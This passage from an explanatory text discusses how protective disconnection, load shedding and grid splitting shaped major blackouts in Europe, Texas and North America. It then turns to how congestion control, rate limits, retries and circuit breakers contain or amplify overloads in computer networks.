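The designer also has to check that the remaining lines can carry the new flows and that each island has power stations able to control its frequency. Timing is difficult too, because a scheme that acts too early may split a grid that would have recovered, but the generators may already be out of step if it acts too late.

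When relays split a grid, nobody has checked that generation matches demand in each island. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic out of service, and one part of the grid then unexpectedly lost generation. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a second, overloaded line disconnected, followed by the area's two remaining connections. Load shedding activated in the resulting island but could not stop the frequency from falling, and the island collapsed at once.

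Preliminary figures in ENTSO-E's *Power system incident in Czech Republic* (2025) put the affected production at about 1,500 MW and the affected consumption at 2,700 MW. If those figures describe the island when it formed, it was 1,200 MW short. With a rating of 1,500 MW and an *H* of 5 seconds, its frequency would have fallen by about 4 Hz a second, passing from 49 to 47.5 Hz in under four-tenths of a second. A relay and a switch need perhaps two-tenths of a second for each step, so the steps could not have kept up. The outage began shortly before noon, and operators had restored all the lost load by 17:35, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2025). Similarly, almost all of Italy lost power in 2003 after the country separated from its neighbours, according to the *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003* by the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas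 (2004).

### The split of 4 November 2006

Continental Europe's grid broke into three parts on the evening of 4 November 2006. The German operator E.ON Netz had switched off a double line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass, and the power moved to other lines. One of these connected E.ON's grid to that of the neighbouring operator RWE. E.ON's relay was set to open the line at 3,000 amperes, and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON said its control staff did not know about the lower setting, but RWE said it had passed the figure on.

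At 22:10:11 E.ON's staff changed the connections in a substation without calculating the effect. They expected the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67, and two seconds later the line opened. Other lines overloaded in turn, and by 22:10:29 the split was complete. Moving production between power stations could have relieved the line earlier in the evening, but UCTE found that after 22:07 this would have taken too long.

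The western area, which stretched from Portugal to part of Germany, lost 8,940 MW of imports, nearly 5 percent of its supply. Its fastest reserves were about 2,050 MW, less than a quarter of the gap. The frequency dropped to about 49 Hz in eight seconds, and load shedding stopped the fall three seconds later. Relays and operators cut about 17,000 MW of demand, roughly 9 percent, and more than 15 million households lost power. About half the cut made up for generators that had disconnected automatically, many of them wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants.

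UCTE concluded that these measures prevented a Europe-wide blackout. The operators were judging their own work, as the stock exchanges did after March 2020, but the case for load shedding is much stronger because investigators know how many megawatts were missing and how many the reserves could supply. Without load shedding to cover the difference, the frequency would have kept falling towards the level at which large power stations disconnect.

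The north-eastern area had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, which raised its frequency to about 51.4 Hz, so load shedding could not help. Wind turbines supplying about 6,200 MW disconnected, which brought the frequency down to about 50.3 Hz. Within minutes they began to reconnect automatically, although the area still had too much power. The frequency slowly rose again, lines in Poland and the Czech Republic overloaded, and UCTE saw a real danger of a further split. In the west, some local companies reconnected customers without knowing that the grid had split, which slowed the recovery.

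The split was an accident, but one connection opened by design. A relay in Morocco cut the link to Spain, through which Morocco had been importing 490 MW, when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz. Algeria and Tunisia made up part of the loss until the Moroccan–Algerian link also tripped, and Morocco, now isolated, had to shed 300 to 350 MW of load. Cutting the link to Spain ended Europe's export to Morocco and moved part of Europe's shortage there.

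Direct-current links convert power at each end, so the two grids they join don't need to run in step, and a fall in frequency on one side doesn't spread to the other. This loose coupling is useful, but it also meant that power kept leaving an area that was cutting off its own customers. The link from France to England carried about 1,990 MW throughout. Operators could have reduced the flow by hand, but chose not to because other reserves were minutes away.

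Two alternating-current grids can rejoin only when their frequencies, voltages and positions in the cycle nearly match. Seven attempts to link the western and north-eastern areas failed. The eighth succeeded at 22:47, on a shorter line, when the frequencies differed by 0.18 Hz. All three areas were reconnected 38 minutes after the split, and supply was back to normal everywhere in less than two hours.

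### The split of 8 January 2021

The cascade of January 2021 started at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, where a connection between two sets of equipment was carrying far more power than usual. Alarms had been sounding for about two hours. The Croatian operator's computer model treated the two sets of equipment as a single point, so its routine checks could not test what would happen if the connection failed. Staff were still discussing what to do when a relay opened the connection at 14:04:25. Within about 20 seconds, lines from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic had also disconnected.

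| | Western area, 2006 | North-western area, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Power missing after the split | 8,940 MW | 5,800 MW |
| Fastest fall in frequency | 0.12 to 0.15 Hz a second | 0.06 Hz a second |
| Lowest frequency | About 49 Hz | 49.74 Hz |
| Demand cut by defence plans | About 17,000 MW, mostly ordinary customers, plus 1,600 MW of pumps | About 1,700 MW of industrial demand |
| Time until the grid rejoined | 38 minutes | About an hour |

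The frequency in the north-western area fell to its lowest point in around 15 seconds, according to the Polish grid operator PSE's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021). It never came near the threshold for cutting off households. French and Italian factories that had agreed in advance to lose their supply disconnected automatically, and direct-current links brought in up to 535 MW from the Nordic countries and 60 MW from Britain. In the south-east, a scheme in Turkey cut 975 MW of generation, which prevented a local blackout and slowed the rise in frequency. ENTSO-E reported that the largest loss of load on any one national grid was about 191 MW, in Romania.

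ENTSO-E judged that operators had handled this split better than the one in 2006, and partly credited lessons from the earlier split, including a shared warning system. The small effect on the public supports this judgment, but the disturbance was also much milder. The frequency fell less than half as fast and stayed above 49.5 Hz, the level at which so many small generators had disconnected in 2006. Reconnection took longer than in 2006.

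Contracts with factories are a good first step in load shedding because the factories have agreed to lose power and can prepare. But these contracts cover only small shortages, and a large one still cuts power to households. Some customers lost power when Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour in July 2021, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). Frequency relays also don't respond to every fault. ENTSO-E (2026) identified gaps in voltage control among the causes of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

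The automatic layers may also have less time to act in future. Solar panels and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics, and add no inertia unless they are designed to imitate it. ENTSO-E (2023) examined many possible splits and found that, if operators do nothing, cases where the frequency in at least one island changes faster than 1 Hz a second become more common between 2030 and 2040. At that speed, shedding would begin after one second, and large power stations could start to disconnect a second and a half later. If both halves of a divided grid exceed the limit, the whole grid could black out, according to ENTSO-E (2025).

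### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, operators had minutes rather than seconds to act, because the shortage grew as one power station after another failed. Extreme cold froze equipment and reduced the supply of natural gas. Between 10 p.m. on 14 February and 1 a.m. on the 15th, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, lost about 6,000 MW of generation. The grid had plenty of inertia, so each loss lowered the frequency only a little. ERCOT first used its reserves and then ordered local companies to cut off customers.

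| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Cut ordered | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 Hz | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 Hz | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 Hz | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 Hz | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Rising (59.69 Hz at 1:57) | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started the nine-minute timers on generators supplying about 17,000 MW. It stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. If the timers had run out, those generators would have disconnected, and FERC and NERC say this could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. That is plausible because the generators were supplying about 28 percent of the grid's power, while the rules required ERCOT to set aside at least 25 percent of demand for automatic shedding.

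Automatic shedding had barely started, because the lowest frequency that night was 59.304 Hz and the threshold for the first step was 59.3 Hz. A few relays fired anyway, cutting about 276 MW. If the frequency had settled between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the generators would have disconnected after nine minutes without the first full step of load shedding firing. Only the operators' orders could prevent this. They took minutes to carry out, which was fast enough for this shortage but would have been too slow in the Czech island.

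The orders saved the grid but could not bring back the power stations that were offline. The total cut reached 20,000 MW that evening. The shedding lasted 70.5 hours, according to *2021 Cold Weather*, Coleman's presentation for NERC. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, during a freeze that lasted more than six. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC connect most of the deaths to the power cuts. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

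Any assessment of load shedding should include those deaths, though not all of them resulted from the operators' orders, since ice also brought down local lines. A total blackout would probably have killed more people, because it would have cut off every home and hospital in the same cold, and ERCOT would have had to restart the grid with frozen power stations and too little gas. But that doesn't excuse how the cuts were distributed.

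Local companies were supposed to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long. They could not cut circuits that served hospitals and other critical customers, and they had to keep at least a quarter of demand connected so that automatic shedding could cut it if necessary. If critical circuits made up 30 percent of demand, 45 percent would be left to share the cuts. On 15 and 16 February ERCOT needed to cut between 14 and 28 percent of all demand. At the upper figure, even perfect rotation would have left each home on the circuits sharing the cuts without power for about 15 hours a day. In practice some companies also had to cut circuits reserved for automatic shedding, which left less demand available for it to cut.

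Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so when local companies cut power to these sites, less gas reached the power stations. In the branching model, this raises *n*, because each cut can cause another generator to fail. Investigators could not tell how much gas was lost this way, because ice was also cutting power to the same sites. In June 2021 Texas passed a law that requires regulators to identify critical gas facilities and give them priority for electricity.

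Texas was also, in effect, already an island. Its grid has no alternating-current connection to the rest of the United States, and its direct-current links can import at most 1,220 MW. Two neighbouring grid operators, MISO and SPP, together imported nearly 13,000 MW during the same storm. At the worst point, about 40 percent of generating capacity was out of service in the southern part of MISO's grid, compared with 39 percent in Texas, but MISO cut off only 700 MW of demand there, for less than three hours. Import capacity explains only part of this difference, because Texas was missing more power relative to its usual winter peak. SPP still had to cut off customers when its imports fell, and FERC and NERC think that if Texas had been able to import more, its neighbours would probably have received less.

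## Can protective disconnection enlarge a blackout?

When a relay disconnects a line or generator to protect it, the equipment still connected has to take over its load. Suppose ten identical lines share a load of 850 MW, and each can carry 100 MW. If two fail, the other eight must carry about 106 MW each. If their relays immediately open any line above 100 MW, all eight disconnect and the whole 850 MW is lost. If the relays allow a small overload for 20 minutes, operators can cut 50 MW of demand in that time and keep supplying the other 800 MW.

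The relays do protect equipment, however. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and a ruined generator or transformer can take months to replace, whereas a grid with intact equipment can restart within hours. Whoever chooses a relay's setting has to weigh damage to one machine against the danger to all the others, but the machine's owner pays directly only for that machine.

### August 2003: overloads that looked like short circuits

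On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to high-voltage lines that touched overgrown trees. Relays correctly disconnected those lines, because contact with a tree causes a fault, a short circuit that lets current escape to the ground. But the power those lines had carried shifted to other lines, and at 16:05:57 relays disconnected the Sammis–Star line, a main route into northern Ohio, although it had no fault.

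The relay on that line divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* drops, and it drops furthest when the fault is close. Relays of this type cover three zones. For a fault in zone 1, the nearest 80 percent of the line, the relay opens the line immediately. For a fault in zone 2, which includes the far end, it opens the line after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line as a backup in case other equipment fails, so the relay normally waits one or two seconds before acting.

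A distant fault lowers *Z* only moderately, and a heavy load can lower it just as much. If voltage falls to 80 percent of normal and the current doubles, *Z* falls to 0.8/2, or 40 percent of its usual value. That value alone doesn't show whether the cause is an overloaded line or a short circuit many kilometres away.

Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines disconnected in this way. Some were in Michigan, where relays were set to cover more than twice the length of the line and to act without deliberate delay. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had gone offline.

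The Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but greatly enlarged it and sped it up. It estimated that without them the lines might have carried their overloads for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. This is plausible, since one Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes that afternoon at 160 to 180 percent of its normal load. But people might not have used the extra time well, because the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility where the trouble began, had failed at 14:14. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would have been more reliable. North-east Ohio had no such scheme, and the Task Force's modelling suggested that one might have reduced or eliminated the later overloads.

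Other disconnections ended the cascade. When the lines between New York and its neighbours to the south-west opened, the north-east became an island, and the failure could no longer spread to the rest of the eastern grid. The island had too little generation and broke up further. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces survived as one piece because they had enough power stations of their own and fast load shedding. In western New York about half the load stayed on.

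### April 2025: load shedding when voltage is too high

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Voltage had risen too high, but the automatic defences were designed mainly to handle low frequency.

Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment and does no net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the abnormal voltages stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance spread across continental Europe.

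A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a roughly constant amount whenever it is switched on, and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 100 units and absorbs 100. If its current falls by 30 percent, it absorbs only 49, and the surplus of 51 raises the voltage.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish operators responded by reducing exports and switching in 11 more lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines damped the swings but made the overvoltage worse. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the swings had pulled voltage down. Operators had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in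 use, according to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculated that when large plants cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds, absorption fell by about 100 megavars, at a typical ratio of 0.203. The disconnections began after this drop. The table also uses *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica.

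| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation that was absorbing 165 megavars | Albustami and Taha |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe | ENTSO-E |
| At 49.5 and 49.3 Hz | Relays cut off almost 2,600 MW of pumps | Red Eléctrica |
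| From 49 Hz | Relays cut off factories and districts | Red Eléctrica |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect | ENTSO-E |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses | Red Eléctrica |

After the Granada transformer disconnected, voltage at the nearby substation rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the next. This was the same kind of cascade as in 2003, except that each disconnection left the remaining plants with excess reactive power.

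Load shedding then raised voltage that was already too high. The customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried less current and absorbed less too. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes the lost absorption of "load & generators", and its panel found that load shedding could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. Albustami and Taha summarise the full report as finding that load shedding worked correctly at the transmission level, but that overvoltages were already widespread before it started and continued during it. They also list the disconnection of load and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute.

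Red Eléctrica went further and wrote that load shedding extended the voltage problem across the country, mainly into the north. As the operator, it had an interest in blaming other parties' equipment. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, also notes that load shedding can worsen overvoltage. These companies and the operator disagree about much else, so their agreement on this point makes it somewhat more credible. Still, load shedding deserves only limited blame, because about 2,000 MW of generation had disconnected before it began, and frequency would have fallen even faster without it.

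Many of the generators should not have disconnected when they did. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts and required plants to withstand 440 for an hour, a margin of only five kilovolts. Some relays measured voltage inside the plant, behind a transformer, where it could be too high even when the main grid's voltage was within limits. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that ENTSO-E's panel found at least ten disconnections that violated the applicable requirements.

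According to Albustami and Taha's account of the final report, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have helped. Three weeks later, voltages above the permitted 420 kilovolts caused a blackout in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that every transformer between the country's 400- and 110-kilovolt networks had disconnected.

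### Data centres that leave all at once

Customers can also disconnect themselves. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a short circuit that occurred at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. Most faults clear by themselves, so the line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, with three attempts at each end. This fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and reduced the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

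About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres. Their equipment had switched the servers to batteries and backup generators, as designed. At many of the sites, the equipment also counted voltage dips, and three dips within a minute typically kept the site on backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

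NERC found that most of the loss came from the interaction between the two rules. One short circuit would not have reached the count of three, and without the counting rule most of the load could have come back within moments. The grid handled the loss easily. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it back down by switching off equipment that produces reactive power.

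PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, says the event occurred in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, and reports a similar loss there in February 2025. A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line out of service and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent. In the branching model, each megawatt lost in the first wave caused the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second, so the cascade died out quickly. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

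The danger comes from how fast these sites are growing. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called the event PJM's largest load transfer and attributed it to the sites' likely response to voltage dips. NERC announced an investigation of the same behaviour at cryptocurrency mines in *Incident Review Posted* (2026). Data-centre owners reasonably fear damaged equipment and lost computing, and batteries protect them from both. But a site can run on its batteries during a dip and return to the grid a moment later, so that the grid does not lose its demand for hours.

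NERC's review of the 2024 event, published in January 2025, recommended that grid companies require accurate models of large loads, study how much demand a fault could remove, use the results when setting lines to reconnect, and agree on how fast customers may return. Companies did not have to comply, because NERC's mandatory standards did not cover data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by 31 December. According to PJM, that set will not include the most relevant requirement, how large a disturbance a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. NERC is expected to add it in 2027.

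### The statistics of large blackouts

The cases show that protection can enlarge a particular blackout. Judging whether it changes how often the largest blackouts happen requires data on many blackouts over many years. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, studied 427 blackouts from 15 years of NERC records. Large blackouts were far more common than if sizes followed a bell curve. Their frequency fell roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a power law.

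Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, fitted a power law to US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Above about 230,000 customers, the chance of a blackout exceeding a given size was proportional to that size raised to the power of −1.3. Blackouts ten times as large are then about 20 times as rare, though the margin of error runs from 10 to 40. If damage grows in proportion to the number of customers, the larger blackouts do about half as much total damage as the smaller ones. Only 59 blackouts were big enough for the fit, too few to rule out curves in which very large blackouts are rarer.

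Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues proposed an explanation in a simulation called OPA. It repeats four steps over many simulated years.

1. Each day, demand varies at random around an average that grows slowly.
2. The program sets the output of the generators to meet demand within the limits of the lines.
3. A few lines fail at random. Power moves to the others, and any line that reaches its limit may fail too. The program cuts demand where it must, and repeats this step until no more lines fail.
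4. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved.

Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and repairs after blackouts pull it back. The simulated grid settles near a critical point where cascades of every size occur. In the branching model, this corresponds to *n* close to 1.

*Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), by Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson, tested ways to make this grid safer. In one experiment, no line could fail until a minimum number of lines had overloaded, which represented operators who can handle a few overloads at once but not many. Small blackouts became rarer but large ones became more frequent. Small blackouts had prompted upgrades to the grid, and without them demand kept growing until many lines were close to their limits at the same time. Other measures made blackouts of all sizes rarer without limiting how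 large they could get, and the ratio of large to small ones stayed about the same.

This result depends on step 4. Real planners also build lines in response to forecasts or reliability standards, and if they build early enough, preventing small blackouts may not reduce the margin. Small failures also don't always lead to repairs. EPRI reports that overvoltage had repeatedly disconnected Spanish generators and customers before April 2025, yet the weakness remained. OPA's simplified power-flow calculation also omits voltage and reactive power, so it cannot reproduce a blackout like Spain's.

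The historical data fit the theory but do not test its most worrying prediction. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite decades of engineering effort. One would expect this from OPA, but growing demand or worse storms could also explain it. A power law does not prove that a grid is near a critical point either. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, showed that a system can have one because its designers protected it efficiently against common failures and left it exposed to unusual ones. Nobody has run a real test, which would compare similar grids that differed in how well they suppressed small blackouts, over a long enough time to count the large ones.

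### How many links between grids?

Links between networks pose a similar problem, because they spread both help and harm. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht used a "sandpile" model and found that an intermediate number of these links minimised large cascades in one network. In the model, units of load land on random nodes. When a node holds as many units as it has links, it fails and passes one unit to each neighbour, which may then fail too. Each unit has a small chance of disappearing as it moves, which stops the load from building up for ever.

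A neighbouring network absorbs excess load, but as links multiply it also sends back more of its own cascades. Each link also lets the nodes at its ends hold one more unit of load before failing, so the combined system stores more load that a large cascade can release. This resembles the build-up of fuel in a forest and explains why adding capacity does not always make a system safer. The best number of links can differ between two networks of unequal capacity, so the number that protects one may put the other at risk.

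The model gives a reason to expect that an optimum exists, but its figure of 7.5 percent of nodes is no guide to building a real grid. Most of its networks were random, although some were based on real power grids. In both cases, a failed node sent its load only to its immediate neighbours. On a real grid, electricity redistributes over every available path at once and can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away. Operators can also disconnect a link during an emergency, whereas the model's links were permanent.

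### When disconnection contains a failure

A relay has to measure something that distinguishes danger from ordinary stress. After 2003, NERC adopted a standard under which a line's relays must generally tolerate 150 percent of its highest seasonal rating, even with voltage down to 85 percent of normal. This gives operators time to respond to an overload, while the relays can still disconnect a line that has a short circuit. For Spain and Portugal, ENTSO-E recommended updating the defence plans to cope with fast changes in voltage. A scheme could, for instance, connect reactors at the same time as it cuts off customers. The scheme also has to check which way power is flowing, because a district full of solar panels may be supplying the grid, in which case cutting it off would deepen the shortage.

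Relays also have to work together. The Task Force found that the settings for lines, generators and load shedding in the north-east had never been coordinated to limit a cascade. Coordination is hardest for voltage. Red Eléctrica argues that overvoltage relays cannot isolate a failing area of a densely connected grid, because nobody knows in advance which substations will be in that area. If so, it is better to require generators to stay connected for longer while automatic controls bring the voltage down. Albustami and Taha developed a program that predicts which relays a given event would set off and looks for a fast correction. It worked in simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 nodes, but to use it, operators would need to know the relay settings inside thousands of privately owned plants, or at least the range they fall within.

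Finally, each part of the grid that remains must be able to run on its own. New England kept running after it separated in 2003, but the Czech island that formed in July 2025 could not sustain itself. When the lines to France opened in April 2025, the rest of Europe had ample generation and was barely affected, apart from a small area of France near the border. Spain and Portugal were already losing power stations too quickly to recover. A direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW from Spain to France almost until the end of the collapse, because its controls held the flow constant regardless of the grid's frequency.

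## How do rate limits keep an overload from spreading through computer networks?

When a relay disconnects an overloaded power line, the load moves to other lines. In a computer network, the load comes back to the same place because senders usually retransmit dropped messages, which add to the new traffic. Resending a lost message makes sense for each sender, but when thousands do it at once, they make the overload worse.

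The engineer John Nagle described how resending data can worsen an overload in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984). Computers send data in small packets, and the receiving computer confirms the packets that arrive. If no confirmation comes back in time, the sender transmits the packet again. On a busy network the confirmation may only be late, and the sender then adds a second copy of a packet that would have arrived anyway. At the extreme, which Nagle called congestion collapse, every packet crosses the network several times and little useful data gets through. Nagle's team pushed its own network into this state and found that it stayed there.

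In October 1986, the internet had the first of a series of these collapses. The data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send would have taken almost seven minutes. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, found that the senders' software was making the congestion worse. The standard method of setting retransmission timers coped with loads of at most 30 percent of capacity. At 75 percent, round-trip times vary by a factor of sixteen, so senders were repeating packets that were delayed but not lost.

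Jacobson's remedy, which Jacobson and Karels (1988) set out again in a revised version of the paper, works roughly as follows.

1. Each sender may have only a limited number of packets in transit at once, called its window. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip.
2. If a confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion and halves its window. Further losses halve it again.
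3. While confirmations keep arriving after that, the window grows by only one packet per round trip.
4. If the same packet needs several attempts, the sender waits longer before each one.

A window of 32 packets therefore drops to 16 after one loss and needs 16 round trips to grow back. The window shrinks faster than it grows because a network fills faster than it empties. The time a queue takes to clear grows as 1/(1 − *ρ*)², where *ρ* is the load as a share of capacity, so clearing it takes 25 times as long at 90 percent load as at 50 percent.

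Jacobson modelled the load in each short interval as new traffic plus traffic left over from the interval before, which equals *γ* times that interval's load. This is the branching model again, with *γ* in place of *n*. When *γ* is above 1, queues lengthen exponentially, and the network recovers only if senders cut back at least as fast as the queues are growing.

In one test, Jacobson sent data over a link that could carry 20 kilobytes a second. The connection delivered 7 kilobytes a second without the gradual start, because it sent almost everything at least twice, and 16 with it. The higher figure would have approached 20 in a longer run. This is direct evidence for one part of the remedy on one connection. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* makes a larger claim in its title, which is harder to test because nobody has run the later internet without these rules, but the collapses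 of 1986 make it plausible. Some newer versions of congestion control respond to rising delay, which gives an earlier warning than lost packets.

The remedy has no central controller, so it depends on senders following the rules. It also limits each connection separately, so a program that opens ten connections gets ten windows.

### Protecting the servers

Congestion control protects the links between computers, but a server can also receive more work than it can do. Engineers usually limit the rate of requests to a server with a token bucket. Each customer's bucket might hold at most 200 tokens and gain 100 a second. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses or delays requests that arrive when the bucket is empty. After a quiet spell, a customer can get 200 requests through at once, but never more than 200 + 100*t* in *t* seconds, or 1,200 in ten seconds. This limit holds whatever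 has gone wrong in the customer's software, but it doesn't cap the total load from all customers. A thousand customers can each stay within the limit and together send 100,000 requests a second, just as many traders can each obey a message limit while all selling at once.

Retry rules slow the programs that send the requests. After a failure, a program might wait one second before trying again, then two, four and eight. The waits also need to be random. If 8,000 programs lose their connections at the same instant and all wait exactly eight seconds, they all return at once, but if each picks a random moment within those eight seconds, about 1,000 return each second. The drawback is that some programs are still waiting after the server has recovered.

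A server can also shed requests, much as a grid sheds load. Suppose it can answer 1,000 requests a second, users give up after one second, and 1,250 requests arrive each second. The queue grows by 250 a second. After four seconds it holds 1,000 requests, so each new one waits a full second, and from then on the server spends all its capacity answering users who have already given up. If it refuses 250 requests a second on arrival, it can answer the other 1,000 in time. Refusing a request has to take much less work than answering it, or the refusals will use up the server's capacity.

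A software circuit breaker sits in the program that makes the requests and has three states.

- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open:** If, say, half of the last 100 requests failed, the breaker blocks all requests for 30 seconds. The program shows an error or uses a stored answer instead.
- **Half-open:** After 30 seconds the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

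A stock exchange reopens to everybody at once, whereas a half-open breaker risks only a few requests. But a breaker can still open when it shouldn't. If a service splits its data across ten databases and one fails, a tenth of requests fail. A breaker set to open when 5 percent of requests fail would also block the nine-tenths that were working.

### How one request becomes 256

Retries are most dangerous when programs call each other in a chain. Suppose a shopping app calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a storage service, which calls a database. Each of the four callers makes up to four attempts before reporting a failure. If the database is down, each attempt by one caller triggers four by the next, so one tap in the app can send 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, requests to the database.

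That is the worst case. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … . This is the series from the branching model, except that it stops after 256 terms. The table compares this average with the average for a system in which only one layer retries.

| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests, four layers retrying | Average requests, one layer retrying |
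|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 92 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 256 | 4 |

The extra layers add little load during small incidents, so those incidents will not reveal the danger. The layers multiply the load only when the database is close to total failure and least able to handle it. The extra load also raises *p*, which produces more retries.

Retrying in only one layer multiplies the load by at most four. A retry budget instead lets each layer add retries equal to at most 10 percent of the requests it receives, so four layers can multiply the load by no more than 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. However, more users then see an error after a brief fault that another attempt would have fixed.

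### Overloads that outlast their cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues called failures "metastable" if they persist after their cause has gone. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system. A feedback loop, such as retries, then keeps it overloaded. The collapse that Nagle described is an early example.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) worked out when an overload can outlast its cause in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. If a system has capacity *C* and feedback can multiply its load by at most *w*, it always recovers by itself when its normal load is below *C*/*w*. In one of their examples, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second normally receives 700. Another program temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, users' programs resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other program stops,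 capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

If retries can at most double the load, the safe load is 1,000/2, or 500 requests a second. Even after fixing the original fault, operators therefore have to turn away more than 200 of the 700 original requests each second until the backlog clears. Then they can accept all requests again. The safe load would be about 4 requests a second with the 256-fold chain, too few for any business to run on, and about 680 with the 10 percent retry budgets.

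In the same model, the server can handle 1,000/700, or 1.43, times its normal load. The system therefore recovers on its own if engineers remove the trigger before retries have raised the load by 43 percent. Longer timeouts give engineers more time by delaying the first retries, but users then wait longer when something fails.

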